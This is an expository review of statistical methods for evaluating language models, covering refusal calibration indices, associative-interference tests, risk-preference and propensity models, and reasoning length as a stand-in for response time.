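When a model declines a factual question, an evaluator can ask it again and insist on an answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure whether models decline the questions they would get wrong. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model declines and the probability that its answer would be wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

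The estimate takes four steps:

1. The model goes through all the questions and may decline any of them.
2. It answers the declined questions again under a prompt that forbids declining.
3. The evaluator counts how many declined questions and how many answered ones the model got right and wrong.
4. A Gaussian copula turns these four counts into a correlation.

A *copula* describes how two quantities vary together without making assumptions about the distribution of either one. The Gaussian version gives each question two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline it and one for the tendency to get it wrong. Both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The model declines when the first score exceeds z(1 − r), where r is the share of questions it declined, and errs when the second exceeds z(1 − μ), where μ is the share it got wrong over both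 passes. The two rates fix the thresholds, so the number of questions that the model both declined and got wrong determines ρ. The last calculation is

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model declines 500 of 1,000 questions. It gets 350 of those wrong when it has to answer them, and 150 of the other 500 wrong. These counts give ρ = 0.59 and an index of 0.57. The table shows what the copula predicts if a prompt makes the same model more or less willing to decline. The factual benchmark SimpleQA uses the F-score to combine the share of correct answers with the refusal rate.

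| Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Accuracy when answering | F-score | Refusal Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 466 | 334 | 58% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 800 | 166 | 34 | 83% | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Accuracy improves and the F-score falls, although the model is no better or worse at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. The prompt shifts the threshold for declining without changing the model's ranking of the questions, just as a change in criterion moves a model along its ROC curve.

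To test this, Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that varied in how strongly they encouraged declining. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of the index averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy when answering and 22% for the F-score. The index was much less stable for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%, than for the other models.

The full comparison covered 16 models, all of them now fairly old. The table shows five of their results on SimpleQA.

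| Model | Correct | Declined | Refusal Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1 gave the most correct answers of these five but was much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at choosing which questions to decline. Across all 16 models, accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. The index also correlated at 0.85 with a measure that takes much more compute, which samples each question 100 times to estimate how often the model declines it.

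However, the index ranked models less consistently than correct answers did. Across eight test settings, agreement between rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index was more consistent only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from every measure.

Pan and colleagues also report that the Gaussian copula fitted better than three alternatives, but this is weak evidence for it. Once the refusal and error rates are fixed, a table of four counts has one free number left, and each copula has a parameter that can match it if the association is positive. Any difference in fit probably comes from the fitting procedure. The stability of ρ across prompts is better evidence, because one value then has to fit several tables.

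A more serious concern is that the estimate treats each question as one the model would always decline or always answer. If a model's probability of declining each question equals its probability of error, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its true rank correlation is 1. But in a single run it will answer some questions that it usually declines, so the estimated index will be only 0.48. An index of 0.5 may therefore partly reflect inconsistent refusals instead of poor judgment about what to refuse. A possible error in the other direction is that replies that still declined in the second pass counted as wrong, which raises the index.

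### Interference and compliance

The two-stage approach also works for tasks in which declining is only a nuisance. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) adapts the Implicit Association Test by counting sorting errors instead of timing answers.

On each trial, a model received a word and chose the pair of categories it belonged to. In the congruent block, the pairs followed the stereotype ("Male + Career" or "Female + Family"), and in the incongruent block they were swapped. A second version of the test used science and arts instead of career and family. Each block had 80 words.

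The first stage of the analysis is a logistic regression that predicts whether the model gave a valid choice, A or B. Refusals and malformed replies count as invalid. The second stage uses only the valid choices and predicts whether the model chose the pair containing the word's category. *Interference* is the drop in the probability of a correct choice from the congruent to the incongruent block. The table gives it in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

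| Model | Valid replies | Interference, career and family | Interference, science and arts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 318 of 320 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 320 of 320 | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 300 of 320 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) |

Compliance was so high that separating it made little difference to the larger effects, though it matters more for the small ones. Claude's two invalid replies both came in incongruent blocks, one in each version of the test. Counting them as errors would have raised its interference for science and arts from 2.0 to about 3.2 points. GPT-5 gave five invalid replies in every block, so they would have cancelled out.

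Separating out the declined answers still doesn't show what GPT-5 would have chosen on those trials. In the worst case, if all five missing choices were correct in the congruent block and all five were wrong in the incongruent one, its interference for career and family would be 6.6 points instead of 0.4. That is unlikely, but it would put GPT-5 close to Claude.

### When both branches have a common cause

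Lyu, Bolt and Westby (2023), in *Exploring the Effects of Item-Specific Factors in Sequential and IRTree Models*, identify the main weakness of response trees. Besides its general ability, a respondent may have an advantage on a particular question that can affect both whether it answers and whether it is right. The second branch, which models whether given answers are correct, then describes a biased selection of respondents.

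Suppose we ask 200 strong and 200 weak language models a factual question about an obscure river, and half of each group saw a page about the river in training. Strong models that saw the page have a 90% chance of answering and, if they answer, a 90% chance of being right. Both chances are 50% for strong models that didn't see the page and for weak models that did, and 10% for weak models that didn't.

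| | Right if all models had to answer | Right among models that answer | Familiar with the river, among models that answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong models | 70% | 76% | 64% |
| Weak models | 30% | 43% | 83% |

Weak models seldom answer unless they know about the river, so the weak models that do answer are unusually well informed. The second branch therefore understates both the question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating a correlation between willingness and ability doesn't solve this, because the tree assumes that the two branches have no link specific to the question.

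Meiser and Reiber (2023), in *Item-Specific Factors in IRTree Models*, agree that this can happen but argue that it isn't the only cause of such distortions and doesn't affect every tree. Selection on general ability alone can make a later branch look easier or harder if the analyst sets the average ability to zero separately at each branch. In trees where the first branch separates agreement from disagreement and the second records how strongly the respondent feels, a factor that raises agreement shouldn't bias the second branch in a consistent direction.

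By the same reasoning, the effect on political scores depends on why models decline. If they answer only when they have a strong view on an issue, the answers will look too extreme but needn't lean left or right. If they mostly decline when their answer would be right-wing, as in the example at the start, the scores from the second branch will lean left.

No purely statistical correction avoids bias in every case. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* simulated skipped test questions and found that counting them as wrong, ignoring them and modelling the omissions could each give biased results. Modelling the omissions did at least show, in every simulated condition, that they were not random.

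With language models, evaluators can collect the missing answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asked models the same 1,000 questions, first without an option to decline and then with one. Every question therefore has a forced answer, and the second branch no longer depends on which questions a model chose to answer. This method suits factual questions better than opinion questions. Wachter and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave substantively different answers on a forced four-point scale than in open text, so a forced opinion may not be one the model would otherwise express.

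## Risk preferences and other propensities

The choice between a safe investment and a riskier one with a higher return has no correct answer. It depends on how much the respondent dislikes risk, so evaluators have to infer that dislike from many choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster did this for 12 language models, using an equation that also includes position bias.

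### A choice model with a position term

Each question offered two portfolios, A and B, and the model replied with one letter. A portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ (the spread of possible returns), both in percent. Its value to the model is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

A positive β means the model is averse to risk, and a β of zero means it cares only about the expected return. The choice then follows

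log-odds of A = α + κ × (V_A − V_B)

The scale κ (kappa) sets how consistently the model chooses the portfolio it values more. The position bias α (alpha) is positive if the model favours the first option. Replacing the option labels A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests that α reflects an option's position more than its letter.

The paper's sample question pairs a safe portfolio (5% return, 10% standard deviation) with a risky one (12% and 20%). The estimates for Llama 3.1 8B are κ = 0.0386, β = 0.00912 and α = 0.172, which give

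safe: V = 5 − 0.00912 × 125 = 3.86

risky: V = 12 − 0.00912 × 544 = 7.04

The difference of 3.18, multiplied by κ, moves the log-odds by 0.123 towards the risky portfolio.

| Order | Effect of value on A | Position bias | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe portfolio first | −0.123 | 0.172 | 0.049 | 51% |
| Risky portfolio first | 0.123 | 0.172 | 0.295 | 57% |

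The model favors whichever portfolio comes first. This order effect, α, is half the sum of the two log-odds, or 0.172. The effect of value alone is half their difference, or 0.123. An evaluator who used only one order and ignored α would get the wrong β, even with the correct κ. With the safe portfolio first, β would be estimated at 0.020, about twice its real value. With the risky one first, the estimate would be −0.002, and the model would appear risk-seeking.

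### Choosing informative pairs

One pair of portfolios is not enough to separate β from κ, because a small effect of value could mean either that the model chooses inconsistently (low κ) or that its β makes the two portfolios about equally attractive. The evaluator needs pairs in which the differences in return and risk vary independently.

Buchanan and Foster built 170 portfolios, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They excluded pairs in which one portfolio was better on both counts, because any risk-averse model would choose it whatever its β. An algorithm then added pairs one at a time, always picking the pair that most increased

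(mean of Δμ²) × (mean of ΔR²) − (mean of Δμ × ΔR)²

where Δμ is the difference in return and ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ². This quantity, the core of a *D-optimal* design, is large when both differences are large and weakly related to each other. They can't be fully unrelated here, because in every remaining pair the portfolio with the higher return also has the higher σ² + μ².

The seven open-weight models answered 680 such pairs in both orders, and the researchers read the log-odds directly. The five proprietary models answered 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times each. The design works less well for the proprietary models because repeated choices are most informative when a model is undecided. A pair provides about 1/25 as much information when a model makes the same choice 99% of the time as when it splits its choices evenly.

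### Estimates and checks

All 12 models were risk-averse. The table shows the open-weight models. Its last column, α divided by κ, shows how much the first position is worth in percentage points of value.

| Model | κ | β | α | α/κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
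| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | −0.57 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest α, but position affects its choices most because it responds so weakly to value. The proprietary models have β values between 0.004 and 0.007. The differences in β are large enough to matter, since the risk in the sample question's risky portfolio lowers that portfolio's value by 1.7 points for Qwen 3 8B and by 6.2 points for Ministral.

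Position decides the answer more often when the options are closer in value. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, all seven models chose it in both orders. When a higher return came with more risk, they picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, and this rose to 42% when the two portfolios had equal estimated value. The 14% contradicts Buchanan and Foster's claim that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios.

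The position bias also varies between pairs. When Qwen 3 14B chose between two identical portfolios, its log-odds favoured one position by more than 7 on average, compared with an α of 1.4 on the estimation pairs. A single α therefore describes the bias poorly, although comparing both orders of a pair still removes it if it is equally strong in each. The equation also predicts that adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others won't affect the choice between them, but for Gemma 4 31B, adding one moved the log-odds between the original two by at least 2.7 on average.

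Replacing the D-optimal pairs with randomly drawn ones changed β by at most 12%. It changed α much more for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.30 to −0.97. All seven κ values rose, by 7% to 47%, perhaps because the log-odds level off when two portfolios are very different, as the D-optimal pairs tend to be.

Wording is a bigger problem for β. A more compact version of the question lowered β from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from the second most risk-averse of the 12 models to almost risk-neutral. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4 31B's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings, so it more plausibly reflects a disposition.

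Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the value equation with a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045. On new pairs, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but the published standard errors put both just outside. The misses are small, and the test shows that the method works on a model that follows the equation, but not that ordinary models follow it.

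### Reasoning before choosing

Four of the models also answered after explaining their reasoning.

| Model | α before | α after | α/κ before | α/κ after | β before | β after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
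| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 | −1.9 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Part of the increase in α comes from the models answering more decisively, since κ rose in all four. Llama's α grew 15-fold, but its position bias measured in points of value only tripled. On that scale, the bias still became stronger in every model, and in Qwen it changed direction.

A comparison of β with and without reasoning therefore needs both orders in each setting. On the sample question with the safe portfolio first, an evaluator who ignored α would conclude that reasoning nearly doubled Llama's β, from 0.020 to 0.039, when β fell by almost half. Correcting for order may also work less well after reasoning, because the model writes a different explanation for each order and the bias may differ between them. Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning, so it is unclear how precise the changes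 in β are.

The result may not apply to models trained to reason. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on risky choices and found that conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options but reasoning models were not. They suggest, from comparing pairs of open models, that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models were also less affected by the position of the relevant document when answering questions about several documents. The four models in the table may have reacted to an unfamiliar instruction to explain themselves first.

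### When both too little and too much cause failure

Some choices have a correct answer, and a strong preference for or against risk can keep a model from choosing it. Suppose the aim is to maximise expected winnings and the options are $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because it has the highest expected value, $15. An overcautious model takes the first option, and a reckless one takes the third.

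Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this example to distinguish capabilities from *propensities*, their term for tendencies such as risk aversion. More of a capability never hurts, so the standard logistic curve only ever rises. For a propensity, they give each item an interval of suitable values, from l to u, and multiply two logistic curves:

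P(success) = S × L(a′ × (θ − l)) × L(a′ × (u − θ))

Here L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and θ is the model's propensity. The first curve is low when θ is too low for the item, and the second is low when θ is too high. If u is infinite, the second curve always equals 1 and the formula becomes the standard two-parameter logistic. The other two terms adjust for the width of the interval, with r as half that width:

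a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

S = 1/L(a′ × r)²

The paper's example is a model that must choose the pot with more money but may have a favourite colour. In the first item, the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, so even a slight preference for red causes failure. In the second item, the blue pot holds $200, so only a strong preference for red causes failure. On a scale from −3 (extreme preference for blue) to +3 (extreme preference for red), reasonable intervals would be −3 to 0 for the first item and −3 to 2 for the second. The table gives the predicted success rates with a = 1.

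| Colour preference θ | Blue pot holds $101 | Blue pot holds $200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 55% | 52% |
| −1 | 95% | 99% |
| 0 | 55% | 99% |
| 1 | 14% | 85% |
| 2 | 2% | 52% |

Without the two adjustments, no model could exceed 67% on the first item or 85% on the second, and the first limit is lower only because that item's interval is narrower. With the adjustments, success reaches 100% at the midpoint of any interval and is close to 50% at both ends.

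The first row is wrong for this task, though. A model that strongly prefers blue would always take the blue pot, but the curve treats −3, the end of the scale, as a real limit. Replacing −3 with minus infinity would solve this, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues don't mention doing so in their estimates.

### Setting intervals and shifting the models

Most item response models estimate a question's properties from many respondents' answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 set each question's interval using a rubric that describes seven levels of the propensity. Starting from zero each time, GPT-4.1 moved down the scale and then up, and judged at each level whether a model at that level would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The last "yes" in each direction became an end of the interval. A model's θ therefore doesn't depend on which other models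 took the test.

They wrote roughly 350 three-option items for each of four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy, so that failures would mostly reflect bias. Twelve models answered them without a system prompt and with system prompts for each level of the propensity from −3 to +3.

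The estimates mostly matched the levels requested in the prompts. For Llama 3.3, estimated risk aversion was −2.13 at the lowest level, 0.02 at the neutral level and 2.22 at the highest. The correlation between the requested and estimated levels was at least 0.90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but in only 4 of the 12 for extraversion. These results are evidence that the scale detects a bias when a prompt creates one. Selective influence also requires that a prompt about risk leave the other three estimates unchanged, and the researchers don't report whether it did.

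The estimates without a system prompt are harder to trust. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion without one, far more risk-seeking than the −0.27 it scored when prompted to be as risk-seeking as possible. A prompt asking for no preference moved it to 1.33. GPT-4o scored −1.34, which is risk-seeking, although Buchanan and Foster found it more risk-averse than most of their models. Zero means maximising the expected return on both scales, so the two results differ in the direction of the bias. But the measure of fit for GPT-4o's −1.34 estimate was slightly negative, so Buchanan and Foster's portfolio result is probably more reliable.

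### Predicting success on other tasks

To test whether propensities help predict behaviour, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which items a model would get right. One version used ratings of how much each item demanded of 18 capabilities, and another also used the item's propensity intervals. They compared the two by AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks successes above failures.

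| Test | Average gain in AUC from adding propensities |
| --- | --- |
| 360 questions, half of them unanswerable | about 0.02 |
| Six existing benchmarks, predicting new items | 0.0015 (not significant) |
| Six existing benchmarks, predicting a benchmark left out of training | 0.019 (p = 0.007) |

In the last test, 10 of the 12 models improved. The intervals also predicted better than their midpoints alone, which makes sense because a midpoint of zero could describe either an item that demands perfect neutrality or one where the propensity is irrelevant.

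The gains are small, and they support a narrower conclusion than Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others, because the classifier used the items' intervals and not the model's estimated θ. A direct test would put a model's θ and the intervals of new items into the two-sided curve and compare the predicted success rates with the observed ones.

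### The propensity battery

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method to many more traits. They released rubrics and 8,376 items for 28 propensities, including need for power, cooperativeness, Machiavellianism and respect for tradition, but have not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities.

GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels, which determined the item's intended interval. GPT-5.1 then set an interval from the rubric without access to the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. Among the largest item sets, the exact match rate ranged from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. Agreement doesn't prove that an interval is correct, because both models worked from the same rubrics and nobody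 has checked the intervals against actual behaviour.

Exact agreement was lowest, at about 8%, for intervals that should end at zero. These intervals belong to items meant to detect a mild bias, and GPT-5.1 tended to extend them past zero. The rubrics may partly explain this. The risk aversion rubric includes a choice between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $220. According to the rubric, a model fails this item once its bias reaches +1, but the rubric also gives +1 as the upper end of the interval. Under the rule used to write the items, the interval should end at 0.

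The battery also makes little use of the two-sided curve. Every intended interval reaches one end of the scale, so no item was designed so that a model could fail it both by having too little of a propensity and by having too much. An ordinary logistic curve, rising for some items and falling for others, would suit these items just as well.

### Response artifacts in the interval model

Buchanan and Foster's equation has a term for position bias, but the two-sided curve has none for position, guessing or refusal. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues removed one source of error by having GPT-4.1 match each reply to an option by meaning, so an unusual answer format shouldn't count as a failure. They don't report asking the same question with its options in different orders.

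A habit of picking the same answer position can look like an extreme propensity. Suppose a test includes the battery's six intended intervals in equal numbers, and each position is correct equally often. A model that always picks option A succeeds on a third of the items of every type. With a = 1, the best-fitting θ is then about +3 or −3, and both fit equally well. A θ near zero fits much worse because it predicts success on most items. Random guessing would have the same effect.

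Refusals can cause a similar error. The curve allows only two outcomes, success and failure, so a refusal counts as a failure. If a model refuses every item, any θ far above or far below the intervals fits perfectly. The estimate for o1 under the most extreme prompt for caution about answering was −13.7, with a standard error of 393, as expected if the model failed every item.

These artifacts are easy to detect because half of the battery's items penalise too much of a propensity and the other half penalise too little. Position habits, guessing and blanket refusal lower success on both halves, while a real bias lowers it mainly on one. At θ = 3, the curve predicts 8% success on the items that penalise too much and 54% on those that penalise too little, whereas the model that always picks A would score 33% on both.

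## Reasoning length as a substitute for response time

The measurement models discussed so far use only a respondent's answers or the probabilities of those answers. A diffusion model also uses the time each answer takes, which can separate causes that produce the same choices. For example, if someone answers "yes" to 75% of a set of questions, response times can show whether the questions contain evidence for "yes" or the person leaned towards "yes" before reading them.

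### How response times separate the causes

The *drift rate* is the average speed at which evidence accumulates, and it is high for an able respondent or an easy question. The *boundary separation* is the distance between the two boundaries, and it is large for a cautious respondent. The *non-decision time* is the time spent on everything except deciding. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also includes a *starting point*, which lies midway between the boundaries for a neutral respondent and closer to one of them for one who already leans that way.

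Call the drift rate v, the boundary separation w, and the distance from the lower boundary to the starting point x. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of the upper answer is

P = (1 − exp(−2vx)) / (1 − exp(−2vw))

and the average decision time is (w × P − x)/v. When the drift rate is zero, these become x/w and x × (w − x). The table compares three invented respondents who all give the upper answer 75% of the time. The times leave out non-decision time.

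| Respondent | v | w | x | Average time, upper answer | Average time, lower answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence favours the upper answer | 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 s | 0.91 s |
| Prior leaning, no evidence | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.58 s | 1.25 s |
| Stronger evidence, less caution | 1.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 s | 0.23 s |

The second respondent starts close to the upper boundary, so the upper answer comes quickly and the lower one takes more than twice as long. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) proves that both answers take the same time on average when the starting point is in the middle. The third respondent is as consistent as the first but four times as fast. With a starting point in the middle, the log-odds of the upper answer equal v × w, so choices alone don't show whether consistency comes from good evidence or from caution.

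Response times can also separate two biases that signal detection theory combines into a single criterion, c. Suppose the first respondent drifts towards "yes" whatever the question contains. The first two respondents then have a d′ of zero and the same c, although the first misreads the evidence and the second has a prior leaning.

Choices and response times do not determine the scale of the evidence. Doubling the noise, the drift rate, the boundary separation and the starting distance all together changes no prediction, so researchers must fix one of them, usually the noise. The estimated drift rate is therefore a ratio of signal to noise. If two respondents differ only in how noisy their evidence is, the noisier one will appear to have a lower drift rate and narrower boundaries.

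Researchers often reduce the number of unknowns further through experimental design. In an example from *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), an experiment varies stimulus difficulty, and the researcher lets only the drift rate differ between conditions. This assumes that difficulty affects only the drift rate, an assumption called selective influence, which needs testing.

### What could stand in for time

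*Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* measured the delay before each answer on surgery exam questions. The median delay was 0.2 seconds for GPT-4o and 2.1 seconds for o3, which reasons before answering. The more common substitute for response time is the number of tokens in the written reasoning, which doesn't depend on the hardware. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a version of the Implicit Association Test that treats a higher token count as a slower response.

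No published study appears to fit a diffusion model to a language model's choices and token counts. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) apply a diffusion model to the human raters whose preferences developers use to train language models. They show that when raters' preferences differ, their choices between two options do not identify the average preference, but adding response times can identify it.

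Token counts would also introduce a problem of scale. Suppose one language model writes twice as many tokens as another for each step of the same reasoning. With the noise fixed at 1, its estimated drift rate would be 29% lower and its boundary separation 41% higher. A wordy style, which is a response artifact, would look like weaker evidence combined with greater caution. Comparing conditions within one language model avoids this problem as long as the conditions don't change its style.

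### The Latency-Response Theory model

The closest existing relative comes from educational testing, where psychologists have long analysed answers and response times together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapt this approach to language models by replacing response time with reasoning length. Their measurement model, LaRT, has two equations:

probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + b)

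log of reasoning length = ω − φ × τ + noise

Φ is the inverse of the z function and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The first equation is an item response model with ability θ and discrimination a, but here a higher b means an easier question. In the second equation, τ (tau) is the language model's speed, ω (omega) is the question's typical log length, and φ (phi) is how strongly speed affects length on that question. If a question typically takes 2,000 tokens and φ is 0.5, a language model with a speed of −1 will write about 3,300 tokens, and one with a speed of +1 will write about 1,200.

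A correlation ρ between ability and speed connects the two equations. Given both traits, LaRT treats response length as independent of correctness. A diffusion model instead derives the choice and its timing from the same process. LaRT therefore cannot distinguish whether a language model is slow because it is cautious, short of evidence or wordy, since τ combines all three.

Xu and colleagues fix the scale by giving each trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They prove that the remaining parameters are identifiable if at least three questions have a non-zero a, at least three have a non-zero φ, and the a values and the φ values each have a positive sum. The last condition is needed because reversing the sign of every a and every θ leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Individual questions can still have a negative a, which sometimes happens when the answer key is wrong.

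### What length adds to accuracy

The researchers tested more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition maths questions: 500 from MATH500, 40 from AMC23, and 30 each from AIME24 and AIME25. They tested models both with and without a worked example in the prompt, then removed sets of results with no correct answers, leaving 138.

On all four benchmarks, more able language models wrote longer reasoning, so ρ was strongly negative, and the correlation was stronger on the harder benchmarks. In a diffusion model, a wider boundary separation and a higher drift rate both make a respondent more accurate, but the first makes it slower and the second makes it faster. The negative correlation would therefore suggest that these language models differ more in how much they reason before answering than in how quickly they accumulate evidence. The sample may exaggerate this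 pattern because it mixes language models trained to reason at length with others that were not.

The correlation makes length informative about ability. Xu and colleagues express the precision of an ability estimate, which is 1 divided by its variance, as

precision = 1/(1 − ρ²) + information from right and wrong answers

The first term is 1 when ρ is 0 and 2.8 when ρ is −0.8, the value used in the simulations. A question with a = 1 that the language model has a 50% chance of answering correctly adds 0.64. When ρ is −0.8, knowing the speed adds 1.8, nearly as much as three such questions, however long the test is. It helps most on short tests and on tests that are much too easy or too hard.

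The researchers combined the three smaller benchmarks and predicted answers to held-out questions. The average absolute error was 0.183 for LaRT and 0.269 for an item response model that used accuracy alone. LaRT had the lower error in all five parts of the data, by 0.013 to 0.156.

However, this measure of error favours overconfident predictions. If a language model has a 70% chance of being right, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.30. Log-loss, which Fei and colleagues used for their position-bias model, doesn't reward overconfidence and would be a better test.

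LaRT's ability estimates were also more consistent. Across five separate sets of 100 questions from MATH500, their total variance was 2.01, compared with 2.34 for the accuracy-only model. But a habit of writing at length is consistent too, so greater consistency doesn't show that the estimates are closer to mathematical ability. LaRT also needed fewer language models to estimate the properties of the questions. With results from 50 models, the error in the a values was 3.9 for LaRT and 28.8 for the accuracy-only model. With 75 or more, they performed about equally well.

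The effect on rankings can be hard to justify. On AIME25, one version of Qwen3-30B answered 15 questions correctly with an average of 5,168 tokens, and another answered 14 correctly with an average of 5,922. LaRT ranked the second model above the first, which Xu and colleagues attribute to that model's greater use of computation.

An evaluator who wants to measure ability should be wary of this. Suppose a developer makes a language model write twice as much without getting any more answers right. With φ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.8, its speed falls by 1.39. Its ability estimate then rises by about 0.14 standard deviations on a test of 30 questions that each provide 0.64 of information, or by about 0.53 if the questions are so hard that each provides only 0.1. Length is useful evidence about ability only while the relationship between the two stays the same across language models.

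That relationship can reverse within a single language model. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, collected 25 responses to each question from eight model variants on four maths and science benchmarks. They sorted each variant's responses into five groups by length and compared the groups' accuracy. Longer responses were less accurate in 29 of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, and the average correlation between length and accuracy was −0.59. This is probably in large part because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some language models reason at length and still fail on hard questions, which may violate LaRT's assumption of a single correlation.

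### Agreement with human response times

The main evidence for using reasoning length in place of response time is that language models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. De Varda and colleagues compared human response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. The published 2025 version covers seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation across problems within a task averaged 0.57, and that the correlation between task averages was 0.97, though the second figure is based on only seven points.

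Both people and language models may spend longer on a problem simply because it has more words. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and eight language models which of two explanations better fitted the beginning and end of a short story. People's response time correlated at 0.67 with item length. After Arthur controlled for length, the correlation between reasoning tokens and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not trained to reason, but this did not differ significantly from the correlation for DeepSeek-R1.

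A single token count is also noisy. Averaging over repeated runs at a higher temperature raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55. The estimate stabilised after 19 runs for that model, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 8 for DeepSeek-R1. A diffusion model would need the individual counts, because it explains the whole distribution of times, but these figures show how many runs an evaluator might need for each question.

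*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) provides a more direct test by controlling the evidence. Seven language models saw a series of letters, one per message, and then said which of two target letters had appeared more often. The number of letters ranged from 20 to 60, and the lead of the more common target ranged from 5% to 20% of the target letters shown. A diffusion model predicts faster decisions when the evidence is stronger. Reasoning got shorter as the lead grew, but its length depended far more on the number of letters.

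In the traces the researchers inspected, the language models went back through the letters and recounted them. The tokens spent on this resemble the time a person spends reading the question, which is part of non-decision time. The task may exaggerate the problem, since a respondent who wants an exact count has no reason to stop early. Still, treating every token as decision time would give the wrong parameters, so an evaluator should at least adjust for input length, as Arthur did.

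The same experiment supports the idea that language models accumulate evidence as they write out their reasoning. When the models answered without reasoning, the last few letters influenced their choice much more than the earlier ones. With reasoning, all the letters had nearly equal influence, as expected if the models were adding up the evidence.

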